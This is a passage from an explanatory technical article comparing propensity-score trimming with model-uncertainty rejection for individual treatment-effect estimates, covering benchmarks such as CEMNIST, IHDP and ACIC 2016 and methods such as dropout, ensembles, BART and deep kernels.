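|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6,000 | about 666 | 1/9 | −1 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | about 666 | all | 1 | +1 | no untreated cases |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | about 666 each | about 333 each | 0.5 | −1 | 0.0060 |
| 0, 4, 6, 8 | about 666 each | about 333 each | 0.5 | +1 | 0.0060 |

The last column is 1/(number treated) + 1/(number untreated). Multiplied by the variance of the outcome noise, it gives the variance of the difference between the two arms' average outcomes. For nines, this is 1/666 + 1/5,334. CEMNIST outcomes have no noise, so this value is only a guide to how much evidence each digit has, assuming noise would be equal across digits. By that measure, the estimate for nines is about three and a half times as precise as for a digit with a score of 0.5.

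A good rule should reject the twos first, since every two was treated, then the eight digits with 333 images per arm, and the nines last. Nines make up half of the images, so at a rejection rate of 50% an ideal rule would keep only nines. A rule that rejects the images with propensity scores furthest from 0.5 also starts with the twos, but it rejects the nines next. With perfectly estimated scores, it would have rejected eight-ninths of the nines by the time it reached 50%, and about 89% of the images it kept would be of the digits with less data.

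Jesson and colleagues compared random rejection, propensity trimming and rejection by epistemic uncertainty, repeating the experiment 20 times with a new dataset and new random starting points for the models. With half of the images rejected, their five neural-network models had a root PEHE of 0.2 to 0.3 under both random rejection and propensity trimming, and 0.0 to 0.1 under uncertainty rejection. A sixth model, built from decision trees, scored 2.0 or 2.1 under every rule. All true effects in CEMNIST are 1 or −1, so predicting zero for every image would score 1.0. The tree model did worse than that because it had failed to learn from the images, which no rejection rule could correct.

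They report more detailed results for one of the networks, a Bayesian version of the Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder, which is designed to infer hidden confounders from noisy covariates.

| Rule, with 50% rejected | Root PEHE | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.295 | 1.0% |
| Propensity trimming | 0.227 | 0.5% |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.037 | 0.0% |

Jesson and colleagues warn that rejecting by propensity score can be worse than rejecting at random. In these results, propensity rejection did somewhat better than random rejection, probably because it removes the images of twos. After random rejection, about one in 18 of the remaining images is a two. If the model missed the effect by 1 on each of those and made no other errors, its root PEHE would be 0.24.

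The share of wrong recommendations is low under every rule, partly because of the dataset. A model trained on 666 treated twos, all with an outcome of 1, predicts about 1 for a treated two. Its prediction for an untreated two is a guess, but the outcome is either 0 or 1, so the predicted probability can't exceed 1. The estimated effect is therefore very unlikely to fall much below zero, and the model will usually recommend treatment, which is correct. A bad guess raises root PEHE but has little effect on the recommendation error rate.

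CEMNIST is better evidence against ranking images by propensity score than against trimming at the usual cut-offs. With the true scores, both Crump's optimal rule and the range from 0.1 to 0.9 would reject only the twos. Crump's rule keeps the nines because their k of 10.1 is less than twice the mean of 7.2 among all images other than the twos. With estimated scores, trimming might reject some nines too. After plotting the estimates for one dataset, Jesson and colleagues judged that an analyst following Caliendo and Kopeinig could reasonably choose cut-offs of about 0.05 and 0.75, and that the lower one would begin to reject nines. But the serious damage comes from making the rule reject 50% of the images when only about 6% lack overlap.

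They also designed the dataset to expose this weakness. They suggest that real data may often contain a large group with a low propensity score and many records. This is plausible for a drug that doctors give to a minority of patients with a common condition, but CEMNIST can't show how often it happens.

### Overlap with many covariates

A fixed propensity cut-off tends to reject more patients as the model uses more covariates. D'Amour and colleagues' result implies that strict overlap will eventually fail if the treatment groups keep differing in each new covariate.

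Suppose half of the patients took the drug, and the two arms differ by 0.2 standard deviations in each of many independent, normally distributed covariates. With 25 covariates, about 5% of patients have a propensity score below 0.1 or above 0.9. This rises to about 48% with 100 covariates and about 93% with 400. Together the covariates nearly determine who was treated, even though no single one separates the arms.

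Real covariates are correlated, which slows this down. In their hospital study of diuretic doses, Gutman and colleagues used about 200 covariates and kept scores between 0.21 and 0.9. Of the 530 test patients, 461 were in that range, helped also by the lack of clear guidelines for dosing.

The rule can reject people because of covariates unrelated to the outcome. For example, two hospital wards may have similar patients, but one ward's doctors nearly always give the drug and the other's rarely do. If the analyst includes the ward in the propensity model, almost everyone gets an extreme score. Without it, the scores are moderate, and the analyst can compare treated patients from one ward with untreated patients from the other. Gutman and colleagues advise leaving out variables like the ward, which affect the treatment but influence the outcome only through it. Caliendo and Kopeinig report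 disagreement about how far to take this. Unneeded predictors of treatment can force an analyst to discard treated people, but some statisticians recommend excluding a variable only if there is consensus that it is unrelated to the outcome or otherwise unsuitable. Leaving out a confounder would bias the estimated effect for every patient the rule accepts.

### Do patients with extreme scores need advice?

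A propensity rule has practical advantages over more elaborate ones. A doctor can understand a rejection to mean that patients like this one nearly always received the same treatment. The analyst can check the scores on held-out patients because the records show which treatment each patient received, whereas treatment effects can't be checked this way. Crump and colleagues observe that the score may be easy to estimate accurately even where the effect is impossible to estimate because no patients were treated. Gutman and colleagues also ask clinicians to look at which covariates drive the score and confirm whether the rejected patients are treated in only one way in practice.

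Gutman and colleagues also argue that rejecting these patients does little harm, because patients with extreme scores consistently receive one treatment and their doctors typically don't need a model to choose it. Their system sends these patients to the doctor whatever the model estimates, then uses a separate uncertainty rule to decide which of the others to defer.

CEMNIST shows how much this argument can matter, because the test applied no penalty to deferred cases. Suppose instead that each rejected image is assigned a treatment the way the data were generated. Twos then always get the right treatment, nines get it eight times out of nine, and the other digits get it half the time. Under the ideal ranking, the model answers only for nines at a 50% rejection rate, and about 22% of all images would get the wrong treatment. Rejecting the scores furthest from 0.5 ranks the model's errors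 less well but would leave about 5% wrong, because it defers mostly nines, which usually get the right treatment anyway. The autoencoder would do better still by answering for every image, with about 1% wrong. This estimate is its error rate under random rejection, which doesn't change the mix of digits and so should give roughly the same error rate as no rejection.

The argument that doctors already know what to do is weaker for less extreme cut-offs. Gutman and colleagues excluded patients with a score of 0.2. About one in five such patients had their diuretic dose maintained or increased, and the rest had it reduced. Doctors who disagree that often might well want advice, so the argument doesn't justify deferring these patients, though there may be good statistical reasons to do so.

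Whether rejecting by propensity score helps also depends on where the model is used. The score reflects how the doctors who produced the records treated their patients. Doctors at a hospital that adopts the model may treat patients differently, or may be newly qualified and have never seen a patient of this kind. It could be useful for them to know that nearly all such patients elsewhere went without the drug, but they wouldn't learn this from a rejection alone.

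Sometimes the reason for an extreme score isn't medical. If a clinic's uninsured patients almost never receive an expensive drug, their scores will be close to zero even though no doctor has judged the drug unsuitable for them. If they are sent back to current practice, they will still rarely receive it. Gutman and colleagues recommend testing whether vulnerable groups have more extreme scores than other patients, and treating any difference as a possible sign of bias in care.

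Doctors can also agree and be wrong. If every doctor at the clinic avoids a drug for kidney patients because they mistakenly believe it is harmful, these patients would gain more from a correct recommendation than almost anyone else. The model can't supply one, because the doctors' belief has kept treated kidney patients out of the records. Rejecting these patients is the right decision for the model, but deferring to the doctors won't correct their belief. Correcting it would take a trial, or data on treated kidney patients from a hospital whose doctors don't share it.

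## Rejecting by the model's own uncertainty

Many models can fit the same records about equally well. Their estimates of a patient's treatment effect are nearly the same when both arms include plenty of similar patients, but can differ widely when they don't. In the 2020 paper, Jesson and colleagues use this disagreement as the rejection score. Unlike the propensity score, it depends on the number of similar patients in each arm. It can also rise for a patient unlike anyone in the records.

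### Splitting the variance

Let ω stand for a model's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and let μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) be its predicted mean outcomes with and without the drug. Bayesian methods don't settle on one value of ω. They give a probability distribution over its possible values, the posterior, which favours those that fit the data. The law of total variance then splits the variance of a patient's predicted ITE into two parts:

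Var[Y(1) − Y(0) | x] = E_ω[Var(Y(1) − Y(0) | x, ω)] + Var_ω[μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)]

The expectation term is the outcome noise, which would remain even if the analyst knew the correct ω. The term Var_ω[μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)] is the epistemic part, the variance of the estimated CATE across plausible models. Jesson and colleagues reject patients for whom this variance is high.

In the simplest case, the analyst estimates each arm's mean using only patients with the same profile. With a vague prior, the score is σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of treated and untreated patients. The table compares the kidney patients with a group whose blood pressure swings widely from day to day.

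| | Unstable blood pressure | Kidney disease | Kidney disease, a million records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of outcomes (mmHg) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Treated / untreated | 100 / 100 | 1 / 49 | 1,000 / 49,000 |
| Outcome noise (mmHg²) | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| Rejection score (mmHg²) | 8 | 102 | 0.1 |

A rule based on total variance would reject the patients with unstable blood pressure first, although the clinic knows their average treatment effect fairly well. A rule based on the epistemic score would reject the kidney patients first, but would accept them if the clinic had a million records.

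Another reason to leave the noise out is that the figures of 800 and 200 hold only if the noise in the two potential outcomes is independent, which no data can confirm. If the correlation between the two noise terms were 0.5, both figures would halve, but the epistemic score would stay the same.

The 2020 experiments provide little evidence on whether including the noise in the score does harm. A reviewer of the paper by Jesson and colleagues remarked that rejecting by total variance seemed to give very similar results to rejecting by the epistemic part. This would be expected if the noise is about the same for everyone, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. In CEMNIST, the outcomes have no noise.

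### The argument from regret

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, give a more formal reason for ignoring noise. Chow's rule compares the cost of rejecting with the expected loss from answering. Franc and Paplham replace the expected loss with expected regret, which is the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true ω:

regret = ℓ(model's prediction, y) − ℓ(best possible prediction, y)

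Each rejection incurs a fixed loss δ. The provably best policy is to reject x when its expected regret exceeds δ and otherwise give the usual Bayesian prediction. The reasoning is the same as for Chow's rule, except that regret excludes error from noise that even the best possible predictor couldn't avoid.

For squared error, the expected regret equals the variance of the predicted mean across the posterior. For a treatment effect, this variance is Var_ω[μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)]. The threshold δ is therefore a limit on this variance. If δ is 4 mmHg², the model answers only when the standard deviation of its estimated effect is 2 mmHg or less.

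A different loss gives a different score. If a clinic only wants a recommendation and measures loss in mmHg of blood pressure, the expected regret is the expected loss in the earlier table, which ranked patients A, B and C differently from variance. Jesson and colleagues use variance to decide when to withhold both estimates and recommendations, but the argument supports it only for estimates.

Franc and Paplham tested their rule on simulated cubic curves, averaging over 3,000 trials at each of several training-set sizes. They measured the regret on accepted inputs across all rejection rates. The epistemic score had the lowest regret at every size. With little data, total variance did almost as well, because most of it then comes from lack of data. With more data, total variance mostly reflected noise and did worse.

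Franc and Paplham's test favoured the epistemic score, since the theorem shows that this score minimises the measure they used. They also gave the model the correct form of curve, the correct noise level and the distribution from which they drew the coefficients. Jesson and colleagues had used these measures of epistemic uncertainty for rejection in 2020, without the regret argument, although Franc and Paplham believe nobody had done so before them.

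### Computing the score with dropout

No one can compute the exact posterior of a large neural network, so analysts approximate it. Jesson and colleagues do this with Monte Carlo dropout.

1. Train the outcome networks with dropout, which randomly sets some hidden units to zero at each training step. The dropout probability was 0.5 before the output layer and 0.1 after the other layers.
2. For a new patient, keep dropout on and run the networks 100 times. Each random pattern of zeros counts as one draw of ω.
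3. Within each draw, subtract the untreated prediction from the treated one.
4. Calculate the mean of the 100 differences, which is the estimated effect, and their variance, which is the score.
5. Reject the patient if the variance is above a threshold.

Here are four draws for each of two patients. Patient D has many similar cases in both arms, and patient E has advanced kidney disease.

| Draw | D treated | D untreated | D effect | E treated | E untreated | E effect |
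|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 10.0 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The mean effect is 2.05 mmHg for D and 2.0 for E, so a doctor who saw only the estimates would treat them alike. But the variance is 0.0025 for D and 6.3 for E, so any threshold between these values accepts D and rejects E. Nearly all of E's variance comes from the treated arm, where the clinic has one comparable case. In practice, four draws are too few to estimate the variance reliably. If the draws are roughly normal, the standard error of the variance is about 80% of its value with four draws and about 14% with 100.

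Jesson and colleagues choose the threshold that would reject the desired share of the training patients. Because the networks were fitted to these patients' outcomes, the networks' draws may agree more closely for them than for new patients. If the new patients also come from a different population, the model may reject far more of them than planned. Those extra rejections may be justified, but a clinic would need enough experts to handle them.

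### When both arms share a network

The variance of the difference between the arms is

Var(μ₁ − μ₀) = Var(μ₁) + Var(μ₀) − 2 Cov(μ₁, μ₀)

With a separate network for each arm, the draws are independent and the covariance is zero. Many treatment-effect networks share their early layers between the arms, so one draw of ω affects both predictions. Suppose four draws for a patient give 6, 8, 4 and 6 mmHg with the drug and 4, 6, 2 and 4 without it. The predictions for each arm have a variance of 2, and their covariance is also 2. The effect is 2 mmHg in every draw, so the model is uncertain about the patient's outcomes but not about the effect.

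The subtraction must therefore use the same draw for both arms. If the analyst used separate draws for the treated and untreated predictions, their covariance would be zero and the score would be 4 instead of 0.

Sometimes the covariance comes from the network's design rather than from evidence. In an extreme case, a single network takes the treatment as an ordinary input and learns to ignore it. Every draw then gives the same prediction for both arms, so the estimated effect and its variance are zero for everyone. The rule would accept all patients, including those who were never given the drug. Separate networks avoid this problem, but they can't use one arm's data to help predict outcomes in the other.

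### Other ways to draw plausible models

Dropout is popular because it takes little extra work. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that it needs no change to training beyond the dropout layers, and only repeated runs of the network at test time. However, the review reports that Bayesian neural networks have consistently done worse than deep ensembles in benchmarks. It attributes this to the common approximations of the posterior, which cover variations around one good solution but miss others that fit the training data equally well and make different predictions elsewhere.

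A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, trained from different random starting points. The networks can reach quite different solutions, but they usually all learn from the same records, so their disagreement reflects randomness in training and omits the uncertainty about which patients happened to be in the records. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates these two sources of uncertainty by retraining on resampled data. In its experiments, randomness in training appeared to account for most of the epistemic uncertainty, which would explain why ensembles work fairly well despite leaving out the other source.

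Gaussian processes calculate uncertainty from distance. The analyst picks a kernel, a formula for how similar the outcomes of two patients should be given how far apart their covariates are. With one noise-free past case at distance d and the most common kernel, the variance of the prediction is

s² (1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

where s² is the variance before any data and ℓ is a length scale. The variance is zero at the past case, 63% of s² at a distance of ℓ, and 98% at 2ℓ. Far from the data, the model returns to the uncertainty it started with, which is what a rejection rule needs. But an exact Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of records, and distances mean little when the inputs are images or whole medical histories. Deep kernels address both problems by first passing the inputs through a neural network and then fitting an approximate Gaussian process to the network's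 features.

### Regression trees and the rules of Hill and Su

Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) add up the predictions of many small decision trees. The fitting procedure repeatedly redraws the trees, and each set is one plausible model. In *Assessing lack of common support in causal inference using Bayesian nonparametrics*, Hill and Su (2013) used the spread of predictions across these sets to decide whom to discard from studies of average effects. Jesson and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks seven years later.

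For a treated person, let s₁ be the standard deviation of the predicted outcome with treatment, and s₀ the standard deviation without it. s₀ is normally larger because the person received the treatment. Hill and Su propose three rules for deciding when s₀ is too large. The "1 sd" rule discards the person if s₀ exceeds the largest s₁ among all treated people by more than one standard deviation of those s₁ values. The other two discard the person if (s₀/s₁)² exceeds a cut-off from a chi-squared distribution, either 2.706 (the 10% level) or 3.841 (the 5% level), which discards fewer people.

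Like the propensity score, the ratio rules do not account for how many records there are. If predictions are simple group averages, an untreated kidney patient's prediction with the drug has 49 times the variance of the prediction without it, whether the clinic has a thousand records or a million. The ratio rules therefore discard untreated kidney patients even when 1,000 other kidney patients have taken the drug. Hill and Su acknowledge that a person may fail these rules only because the records are so informative about the treatment that person received.

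Hill and Su's main argument for BART is that it takes account of the outcome. In one simulated example, a covariate strongly affects who receives treatment but not the outcome, like the hospital ward in the earlier example. The usual propensity rule discarded 62 of the 112 treated people. The 1 sd rule discarded 7, one ratio rule discarded 18, and the other discarded none. Another example had 40 covariates, and untreated people were missing from two regions of the covariate space. Only one of these regions mattered for the outcome. The 1 sd rule mostly picked out that region, while the propensity scores depended partly on covariates unrelated to either treatment or outcome. Hill and Su caution that each example is a single simulated dataset and can't establish which method is better.

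In a simpler example, Hill and Su simulated 120 students in an educational programme, with few untreated students among those with high pretest scores. BART's intervals widened in that range, but its 95% interval for the average effect on treated students, 7.7 to 11.8, still excluded the true effect of 12.2. After each of the three rules removed the same 29 students, the estimate was 8.2 and the true effect for the rest was 8.0. The uncertainty was too small but still highest for the right students, which is enough for a clinic that rejects a fixed share of patients, though a clinic that uses a threshold such as 2 mmHg also needs the size of the uncertainty to be right.

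These rules need some changes before a clinic can use them on new patients, who haven't received either option and so have no observed arm as a benchmark. The variance of μ₁ − μ₀ can be calculated without that benchmark.

### Negative sampling

Negative sampling trains a network to give uncertain predictions on unfamiliar inputs by adding examples from outside the data and penalising confident predictions for them. It is usually impractical because inputs can be unfamiliar in too many ways. Jesson and colleagues point out that poor overlap is an exception, because the unfamiliar inputs are the same past patients paired with the treatment they didn't receive. The analyst can create these inputs by flipping the treatment label.

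The Bayesian version of the Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder is designed to be uncertain about a treatment that no similar patient received. For each patient, the model infers a distribution over hidden factors, then predicts the outcome from them. During training, every patient also passes through the branch for the treatment they did not receive. They have no outcome to fit in that branch, so the only training term pulls the distribution of the hidden factors towards the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. If many similar patients received that treatment, fitting their real outcomes counteracts the pull. Without any such patients, the predictions should stay uncertain.

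In a one-dimensional illustration, negative sampling raised uncertainty where overlap was missing and made it rise more sharply at the edge. It made no measurable difference on CEMNIST. With half of the images rejected by uncertainty, root PEHE was 0.037 (standard error 0.009) with negative sampling and 0.033 (0.007) without. The rate of wrong recommendations was zero to three decimal places for both versions. The plain version was already so accurate on CEMNIST that a harder dataset would be a better test. Negative sampling also can't help with a patient who is unlike anyone in either arm, because flipping labels never creates such a patient.

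### Does uncertainty rise away from the data?

The whole approach relies on the draws disagreeing where data are missing. For dropout, the training loss explains only part of why they might. With a squared-error loss, the average loss for a past patient over all dropout patterns is

(y − mean prediction)² + variance of the predictions

Training therefore pushes the variance down at every past patient, and pushes harder on profiles with many patients, which favours low scores where data are plentiful. But no term in the loss raises the variance where there are no patients. The variance there depends on the weights the network learned from the patients it did see.

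Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found that dropout uncertainty often doesn't rise where there are no training data. They trained models on 15, 50 or 150 points from a simulated curve, with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a carefully sampled Bayesian neural network both became more uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The variance from dropout stayed roughly constant, and was sometimes lower where there were no data. The same happened with two inputs and 10,000 training points, even though the dropout network's errors in the gap were large. A rejection rule using such scores would hardly do better than chance at finding patients in regions without training data.

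Combining dropout networks with different random starting points brought the uncertainty closer to that of the Gaussian process, because the networks disagreed most where data were scarce. This makes a single dropout network a risky choice, but the evidence comes from small networks on simple curves, and dropout did rank the CEMNIST images well. Djupskås and colleagues say more experiments are needed before rejecting the method.

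Ensembles can also be overconfident. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) tests models of turbulent flow outside the region they were trained on. A deep ensemble represented uncertainty second best, after an exact Gaussian process, but it was overconfident at the border of the training data. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), the members of an ensemble learned such similar functions that they kept agreeing under covariate shift, even as their errors grew.

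More exact Bayesian sampling doesn't guarantee that uncertainty rises away from the training data either. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) trains Bayesian neural networks on part of a curve and tests them on the rest. Two of them showed none of the expected increase in uncertainty, including one fitted by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive sampling method that many researchers treat as a reference.

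Other results are more favourable. *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (2025) blends pairs of digit images, and its Bayesian networks were generally most uncertain about blends far from either original. On a simple classification dataset in *Can we trust our models?* (2026), none of the Bayesian or ensemble methods had badly calibrated epistemic uncertainty. The reliability of a method's uncertainty therefore depends on the network, the approximation and the data, so a clinic can't infer it from the method's name.

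Trees are limited in a more predictable way, because a tree's prediction stops changing with age beyond its last split on age. If the oldest patient in the records is 85, every BART draw gives a patient of 86 and a patient of 105 the same estimate when their other covariates match. The variance is also the same, so the score doesn't reflect how much further the older patient is from the data.

### Feature collapse

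Deep kernels inherit the Gaussian process's sensitivity to distance, but they measure distance between the features a neural network computes, not between the patients themselves. If the network gives an unfamiliar patient the same features as a familiar one, the Gaussian process returns a confident prediction. This failure is called feature collapse, and van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) show in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* that the usual training objective encourages it.

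The objective includes a complexity penalty, log |K + σ²I|, where K contains the similarities between all pairs of training cases, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. For two training cases with similarity k to each other and 1 to themselves, and a noise variance of 0.1, the determinant is 1.1² − k². When k is 0, the penalty is 0.19. If the network moves their features together until k is 0.99, the penalty falls to −1.47. Training therefore rewards the network for moving features closer together as long as it can still fit the outcomes, and nothing prevents it from mapping unfamiliar inputs to the same region.

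The remedy is to make the network f roughly preserve distances:

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

The lower bound keeps the network from mapping different inputs to the same representation, and the upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large jumps. Van Amersfoort and colleagues approximately enforce both bounds with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, and spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances. They call the model DUE, for deterministic uncertainty estimation. To estimate treatment effects, DUE takes the treatment as an extra input and samples the treated and untreated outcomes jointly, so the variance of their difference includes their covariance.

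One experiment tested whether models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles were more uncertain about images of house numbers. The score is the chance that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random photograph, so guessing gives 0.5. One deep kernel without constraints scored 0.498, although it classified 93.6% of the photographs correctly. The constrained version scored 0.959. Another deep kernel scored 0.876 without the constraints and 0.958 with them. The constrained versions also used a more modern network, which scored 0.932 with an ordinary output layer and no constraints, so part of the gain may come from the network. An ensemble of five networks scored 0.967 but took five times as long to train.

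DUE also had lower errors than the dropout networks on the IHDP data. However, van Amersfoort and colleagues warn that its uncertainty is not guaranteed to be correct, and that layers that shrink an image break the lower bound.

Hill and Su claim that BART has an advantage because it can ignore covariates unrelated to the outcome. A network that preserves distances must keep patients apart whenever their covariates differ, so it can't entirely ignore an irrelevant covariate such as the hospital ward, and may reject patients because of it. But a model can learn that a covariate is irrelevant only for the kinds of patient in its data. If every treated patient had healthy kidneys, kidney function would hardly help to predict outcomes on the drug, and m₁ might ignore it. It would then treat a patient with kidney disease like any other patient and give a confident estimate. When the patients missing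 from the data differ in a way that affects the outcome, a rule that rejects too many patients is safer.

Zhang, Bellot and van der Schaar (2020) raise a related concern in *Learning Overlapping Representations for the Estimation of Individualized Treatment Effects*. Networks that make the features of treated and untreated patients look alike can erase information that affects both treatment and outcome, which creates hidden confounding in the features even if the original covariates had none. Their deep-kernel method, DKLITE, encourages features from which the original covariates can be recovered. They also show in a simulated example that the variance of the prediction for the untaken treatment reveals poor overlap better than standard distances between the two groups do.

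But DKLITE trains its features to make this variance small for past patients. That may improve the estimates, as the error bounds suggest, but it could also make the variance a less reliable warning. If training reduces the variance for patients who have no counterparts in the other arm, a rejection rule based on it may accept them.

### Models that agree and are wrong

The variance measures uncertainty only among the models that the analyst allowed. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 8 mmHg for everyone up to age 70, but the benefit shrinks by 1 mmHg for each year after that, so at 80 the drug raises blood pressure by 2 mmHg. A clinic has patients spread evenly between 50 and 70 in both arms and fits a straight line of blood pressure against age in each arm. For a patient of 80, the lines give an effect of about 8 mmHg. With outcome noise of 10 mmHg and 100 patients per arm, the standard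 deviation of that estimate is 5.1 mmHg, which might be enough for a rejection. With 10,000 patients per arm, it falls to 0.5 mmHg, low enough for the model to predict, but the estimate is still wrong by 10 mmHg.

Flexible models reduce this risk but don't remove it, because every method fits some functions more readily than others. *Position* (2025), a critique of methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, describes a deep ensemble whose members all share the same bias. The resulting errors were counted as noise in the outcome, so the noise estimate was too high and the epistemic uncertainty estimate too low. A rejection rule that ignores noise would then miss the only sign of these errors. Models can also produce similar effect estimates that are all biased by hidden confounding.

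A clinic can check part of this before using an uncertainty score. It can remove a known group from the training data, such as patients with diabetes, retrain the model and see whether the score rises for them. It can also compare each of these patients' recorded outcomes with the model's prediction for the treatment they received. The test needs a removed group because ordinary held-out patients resemble the training data, and van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that tests on such patients can't detect feature collapse. If the score doesn't rise for the diabetic patients, the clinic has little reason to trust it for groups missing from its records.

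## Benchmark tests of propensity rejection against uncertainty rejection

In their 2020 paper, Jesson and colleagues designed the CEMNIST images to expose a weakness of the propensity score. They also compared rejection rules on IHDP and ACIC 2016, two benchmarks that other researchers had built for other purposes. They knew of no earlier comparison of such rules for CATE estimates, though Hill and Su had compared rules for average effects.

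### Data, rules and models

Jesson and colleagues averaged their IHDP results over 1,000 repetitions, each with newly simulated outcomes for the same children. In a second version, they created a shift by removing the children of unmarried mothers from the training data but keeping them in the test set. They also hid the mother's marital status from the models.

About half of the children had unmarried mothers, so a rule that rejected all of them would reject about half of the test set. The models could identify these children only from their other covariates. In the 2020 paper, a logistic regression on those covariates predicted marital status with 75% accuracy.

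The ACIC 2016 training and test sets come from the same population, so the difficult cases are mainly people with poor overlap or few similar records.

The comparison included five rules: random rejection, propensity quantiles, propensity trimming, epistemic uncertainty and predictive uncertainty. Predictive uncertainty is the total variance, including outcome noise.

Jesson and colleagues applied these rules to BART, which is built from regression trees, and to five neural networks with dropout. The simplest was a T-learner with a separate network for each arm. TARNet shares its early layers between the arms and then splits into two branches. Counterfactual regression adds a penalty to TARNet that makes the features of treated and untreated people similar, while Dragonnet adds a branch that predicts the treatment. The fifth network was the Bayesian version of the Causal Effect Variational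 Autoencoder.

### Errors after rejection

The table gives some of the 2020 results. Each figure is the root PEHE among the people whom the rule did not reject.

| Test and model | Share rejected | Random | Propensity | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted IHDP, two networks | 50% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Shifted IHDP, regression trees | 50% | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| ACIC 2016, two networks | 10% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

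Random rejection leaves the average squared error unchanged apart from chance, so the "Random" column also estimates the error with no rejection. On ACIC 2016, the mean squared error was 2.1², or 4.4, for everyone and 1.5², or 2.25, for the 90% of people whom the uncertainty rule kept. Those people contribute 0.9 × 2.25 = 2.0 of the 4.4, so the 10% whom the rule rejected account for more than half of the squared error.

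The 10% whom the propensity rule rejected account for about 18%, though rounding in the published figures allows anything from 10% to 26%. The propensity rule was probably better than chance, but much worse than the uncertainty rule. These calculations are rough because they treat averages over many datasets as if they came from one.

On shifted IHDP, the uncertainty rule rejected half of the children, and they account for about 84% of the squared error with two networks and 76% with regression trees. The children whom the propensity rule rejected account for 50% and 46%, about the same as with random rejection.

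*Structural and Statistical Uncertainty in Observational Causal Machine Learning at Scale* (Jesson, 2023) presents the comparison again. It reports that rejection by uncertainty also gave significantly lower recommendation error rates than the propensity rules on IHDP, shifted IHDP and ACIC 2016, while withholding fewer recommendations.

### What the shifted test can show

The propensity rule was unlikely to do well on shifted IHDP. Its model was trained only on children of married mothers, so it could give moderate scores to children of unmarried mothers, just as a model trained at the clinic for over-60s could give a moderate score to a man of 25. The shifted test therefore confirms that a score meant to detect poor overlap doesn't detect people unlike those in the training data.

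Jesson and colleagues didn't test a detector that measures how common a person's covariates are in each arm, which would have been a more demanding comparison. They also didn't test a rule based on conformal intervals, which come with guaranteed error rates. Their test therefore can't show whether a clinic needs a Bayesian neural network to find these children or a simple measure of distance from the training data would work as well.

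The 2020 tests also compared the rules only as alternatives, whereas Gutman and colleagues combine them. A combined rule might reject some people whom a poorly calibrated uncertainty score misses. But at a fixed rejection rate, it would use some of its rejections on people with extreme propensity scores whose effects the model estimates well. The 2020 results don't show whether the benefit would outweigh the loss.

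ACIC 2016 is a fairer test of the propensity score because its people resemble those in the training data. The uncertainty rule still did much better there, which is the strongest evidence for it in the 2020 comparison. This is plausibly because an uncertainty score can also reflect small groups, such as the blood disorder patients in the earlier example, and outcomes that change quickly with the covariates.

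### Hiding marital status may change the outcomes

Shifted IHDP is not a pure covariate shift if marital status affects the outcome. The models' inputs exclude marital status, so children with the same inputs can have different outcome distributions in training and testing.

According to *Causal-EPIG* (2025), testers usually simulate IHDP outcomes by giving each covariate a random coefficient, which is zero with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. If Jesson and colleagues used this procedure and included marital status among the covariates, marital status would affect the outcome in about 40% of the repetitions.

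The resulting errors can be large because the untreated outcome is an exponential function of the covariates. Suppose marital status is coded as 0 or 1 with a coefficient of 0.4, and an untreated child of a married mother has an expected outcome of 10. An otherwise identical child of an unmarried mother has an expected untreated outcome of 10/e^0.4, or about 6.7. The treated outcome is linear, so it differs by only 0.4 between the two children. Their true effects therefore differ by about 2.9, but the model has to give both the same estimate.

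The hidden variable doesn't confound the training data, because every mother in that data is married. A model could estimate the effects for the training children perfectly and still be wrong by 2.9 for the child of the unmarried mother. If that child's other covariates are typical of the training data, no rejection score computed from that data will detect this error.

Neither rule can detect errors caused by this flaw, so it doesn't clearly favour either one. Because of it, though, the remaining root PEHE of 1.3 may include errors that no amount of data on married mothers could remove. True hidden confounding is a different problem. When Jesson and colleagues hid a confounder in IHDP in a 2021 test, the epistemic rule lowered the recommendation error rate only moderately as it deferred more people.

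The strength of the link between marital status and treatment is also unclear, because Jesson and colleagues call it mild but give a log odds ratio of 2.22, which is not mild. With that ratio, the odds of treatment are about nine times (e^2.22) as high in one marital group as in the other. If the two groups are equally large and 139 of the 747 children are treated, about 32% of one group and 5% of the other would be treated.

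If 2.22 is the odds ratio itself, the shares are about 24% and 13%, which fits the description better. The propensity rule's model learns from one marital group and then scores the other, so its scores for the missing group could be far too high or too low if the shares are 32% and 5%. The error would be smaller with shares of 24% and 13%.

### The rejection rates may not match

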